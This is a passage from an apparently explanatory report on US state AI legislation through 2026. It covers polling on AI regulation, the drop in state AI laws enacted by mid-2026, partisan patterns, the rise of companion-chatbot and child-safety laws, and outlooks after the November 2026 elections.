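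Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, agreed that opinion had moved. He said legislators became more interested in the subject as polls turned more negative and "more people were supportive of some sort of regulation". His account is more credible because his group lobbies against many of these bills.

But people who tell a pollster they want "some sort of regulation" may want warnings on children's chatbots, a ban on releasing dangerous models or a single mild federal law, and companies would fight only some of these. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation too. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people support a particular duty and whether states or Congress should impose it. Support also matters less if few people base their vote on it, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose survey.

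States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. Federal threats may have discouraged some states, but a simpler explanation is that fewer legislatures meet in even-numbered years and some of those that do hold shorter sessions, as NYU CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) had pointed out in advance.

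Brennen found no simple pattern in which states had passed AI laws and which had not. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed one, as had 69% of those under full Democratic control. States with an AI law stood to lose less federal broadband money on average than states without one, $742 million compared with $921 million, but he calculated that adding California alone to the first group would reverse this. California has since passed several AI laws.

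The subjects of the laws changed more than their number. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Brennen writes that broad laws against algorithmic discrimination suffered a "near total collapse" over the same period. In his December order, Trump had said that the federal government should not preempt state rules on child safety, so legislators could regulate chatbots for children with less fear of a federal challenge. Public worry about children also favored these laws. Industry groups can therefore still help stop a broad law on hiring or lending software, but they now struggle to stop one that protects children.

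Advocates of stricter rules expect more gains in 2027. In November, Democrats won back a majority of governorships and legislative chambers for the first time since 2010 (Chenoweth, 2026, *Tech accountability advocates see opening in new Dem statehouses*). But party control is a weak guide to what governors will sign, since Democratic governors issued seven of the nine vetoes described earlier.
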